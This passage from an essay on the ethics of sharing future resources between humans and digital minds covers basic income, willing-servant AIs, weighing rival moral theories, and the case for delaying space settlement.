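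A shared basic income would run into trouble even sooner. Suppose a state has just enough money to keep its ten billion humans alive, and a digital mind costs 1/120 as much to support. If digital minds qualify on the same terms, equal payments drop below what humans need as soon as any join. At 1.2 trillion claimants, the payments barely support a digital mind. Distributing the money by need wouldn't save the humans either, because, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the same sum might keep a human alive for a day or a digital mind for a year.

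They consider rules that we might also accept for humans who could copy themselves. Parents might have to post a bond to cover a new mind's needs, or get a permit under a quota. Someone who made copies of herself might have to share her vote with them. These rules would prevent anyone from winning an election by copying herself a million times, but the copies could reasonably complain that, after living separate lives for a century, each still had only a tiny fraction of a vote.

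Another approach is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the human share and would design their successors to want this too. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But the minds would consent only because we had designed them to, and many people would object to engineering a child's genes for the same purpose.

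Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. Parents could leave a child's ordinary genetic make-up alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some preferences for a new mind. An engineered child might also have hidden desires that conflicted with the one her parents chose, but a designer might be able to avoid such conflict in a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a "light touch", with minds that respect human interests but are otherwise free to pursue their own projects.

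### Bales's objection to willing servants

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create minds whose only wish is to serve us. He considers AIs about as intelligent as humans that enjoy their work and could leave whenever they liked, but never would because they want nothing else. He thinks this impairs their autonomy, their ability to govern themselves. A servant wants to vacuum because a person wants a clean room, and wants to cook because a person wants dinner. Bales compares such a servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who chooses her clothes, guests and activities to please her husband. Even she would have some desires of her own, which the AI servant lacks.

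Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended designing robots that want to serve. One defence of creating such robots is that they aren't worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. Bales replies with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. Chomanski agrees that creating artificial servants with humanlike moral status may be immoral, but argues that the criminal law shouldn't forbid it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

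The minds in policy C could raise families, make discoveries and spend nearly all their resources as they wished, so they needn't be servants. Bales discusses Alfred Mele's account, on which a desire implanted at creation threatens autonomy if the person can't in practice get rid of it. On that account, a mind that serves humans to some extent can still be autonomous if it can change enough of its other desires. This supports the light touch. But Bales also thinks that giving someone a desire because it serves her creator's interests can impair her autonomy, whatever the desire is about. Minds designed to protect human property would have at least one desire of this kind.

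Autonomy also conflicts with stability. If the minds can give up their respect for human property, some probably will over millions of years. If they can't, the agreement is safer, but we have permanently fixed part of their character for our own benefit. We could instead give them reasons they might accept for themselves. For example, each generation of digital minds may one day face much more capable successors, so it has an interest in a rule that newcomers don't dispossess those who came before. Relying on that motive would respect their agency, but it would give humans less security than a desire the minds couldn't change.

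### Weighing rival theories

A person deciding whether to support policy C may not know which moral theory is true. One method is to give each theory a probability, multiply that probability by the value the theory assigns to each future, and add up the results. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this method to three theories, each with a probability of one third. One, the unbounded theory, puts no limit on how good or bad a future can be. Another limits both, and the third limits only how good a future can be.

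| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The values for common-sense utopia average about 0.533. A guaranteed common-sense utopia would therefore be as good as a gamble with a 53 per cent chance of the best future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the chance of the best future as 54 per cent, slightly more than their listed values imply.

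This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three theories. The theories don't require this. Multiplying every value in one column by 10,000 doesn't change how that theory ranks the options, but it gives the theory much more influence over the average.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest comparing theories in pairs instead. The unbounded theory and the one bounded only above seem to treat bad things the same way, so they should assign the same value to the worst future. To make them match, we multiply the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded theories already assign the same value to the best future, so we leave them as they are.

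The choice of scale matters in another of their examples. A safety-focused option has a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The next table uses the values above, with "near-best" counted as the best future and "dystopia" as the worst feasible one.

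| Theory or method | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Bounded above only | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average on the original scale | 0.53 | −333 |
| Average on the pairwise scale | 167 | 1,667 |

The upside-focused option is far worse than extinction on the original scale but about ten times as good as the safe option on the pairwise scale. The probabilities of the theories and the best option under each theory haven't changed, and the safe option is still best under two of the three.

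The original scale always gives the best feasible future a value of 1, which has an absurd implication. When astronomers began to realise in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than people had thought, we should have given the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about people on Earth. But the pairwise scale lets one theory dominate. If the other two theories are equally likely, the upside-focused option wins whenever the unbounded theory has a probability above about 8 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a statistical method that equalises how much the stakes vary from theory to theory, and calculate that the safe option then wins narrowly.

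The pairwise scale can still support sharing if the human share is small enough. Suppose the best digital future is worth 10,000 units on the total view, while policy C is worth 0.9 units more than B on an ordinary human view. Giving humans a 0.01 per cent share loses one unit of value on the total view, so C has the higher expected value only if the total view is less than about 47 per cent likely. But reserving the Milky Way for them loses only half a millionth of a unit on the total view. If that gives humans nearly the same benefit, it is worth doing unless the total view is more than 99.9999 per cent likely.

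Shulman and Bostrom note that, under some ways of handling moral uncertainty, we should give everything to super-beneficiaries even if we think this probably isn't best. They find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans, even if we think giving super-beneficiaries everything would probably be better.

### Value as a product of factors

Agreeing on how to share the universe wouldn't guarantee that anyone used their share well. Moorhouse and MacAskill use their multiplicative model to show how much value could still be lost. They assume that the factors are independent and that each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its average is a half. With five factors, the average value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03.

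Most futures do badly in this model. A future has to score only 0.034 to be in the top quarter, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Five factors at 0.9 give a value of 0.59, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the value to 0.07. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except that she has severe depression.

The model probably overstates the difficulty because its factors are independent. A society wise enough to protect autonomy might also be good at preventing misery. If all five factors always had the same value, the average would rise to one sixth, or about 0.17. That is still low, and adding more factors would lower it further.

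The model gives us a reason to try different ways of living before committing to one. If a thousand communities each got an independent result, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one scoring 0.48 or more. The others could then learn from it, if they could recognise its success and were still free to change.

### Waiting before settling space

Delaying irreversible settlement would give people time to learn. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity may claim essentially all the resources it will ever have in the first periods of expansion. If AI causes explosive industrial growth, that expansion could begin within years or decades. A first-come, first-served rule might give most of the universe to whoever was most eager to grab it. Giving everyone alive an equal share could also go badly if many people wasted theirs and nobody could trade.

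Distance makes early mistakes hard to undo. Suppose a civilisation sends out self-copying probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light and regrets it a thousand years later. A signal sent then would take another 99,000 years to catch the leading probe. By that time, the probe would have travelled far enough to cross the Milky Way, and the signal would work only if the probes obeyed it.

On the total view, delaying expansion by a thousand years would lose very little value, as Bostrom's comparison of speed with safety implies. If what people learned in that time raised the expected value of the future from 3 to 4 per cent of its potential, it would increase by a third. People alive now could also have longer lives and plenty of resources within the solar system while expansion beyond it was on hold.

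The risks of delay are more serious than the lost time. Somebody would have to stop every group capable of launching a probe, perhaps for centuries. Like Bostrom's singleton, that authority might impose bad values, and it might never give up its power. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society can become so afraid of moral error that it turns overbearing and paranoid and suppresses the openness it needs to learn. If the delay added a ten-percentage-point risk of permanent tyranny, the gain from 3 to 4 per cent would still be worth that risk on average, but a gain from 3 to 3.1 per cent would not.

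Carlsmith's example of the two friends suggests that more thought might not produce agreement either. Forethought adds that people might rely on different AI advisers, which could drive their views further apart. Some people might refuse to reflect at all, and others might discover what is right but not care.

The timing of a bargain therefore matters. While people are still fairly poor, most of their wants have limits, so a small share of future resources might satisfy them. If they wait until they are very rich, they may be left with only the wants that no share can satisfy. So humanity could try to agree to some protections early, such as a reserved region for humans and a ban on threats, and postpone decisions about distant galaxies. But an early bargain could also make a mistake permanent, especially if digital minds that didn't yet exist had no one to represent them. One safeguard would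 be to give the first settlers temporary rights to what they reached instead of permanent ownership, though someone would have to enforce the terms when those rights expired.
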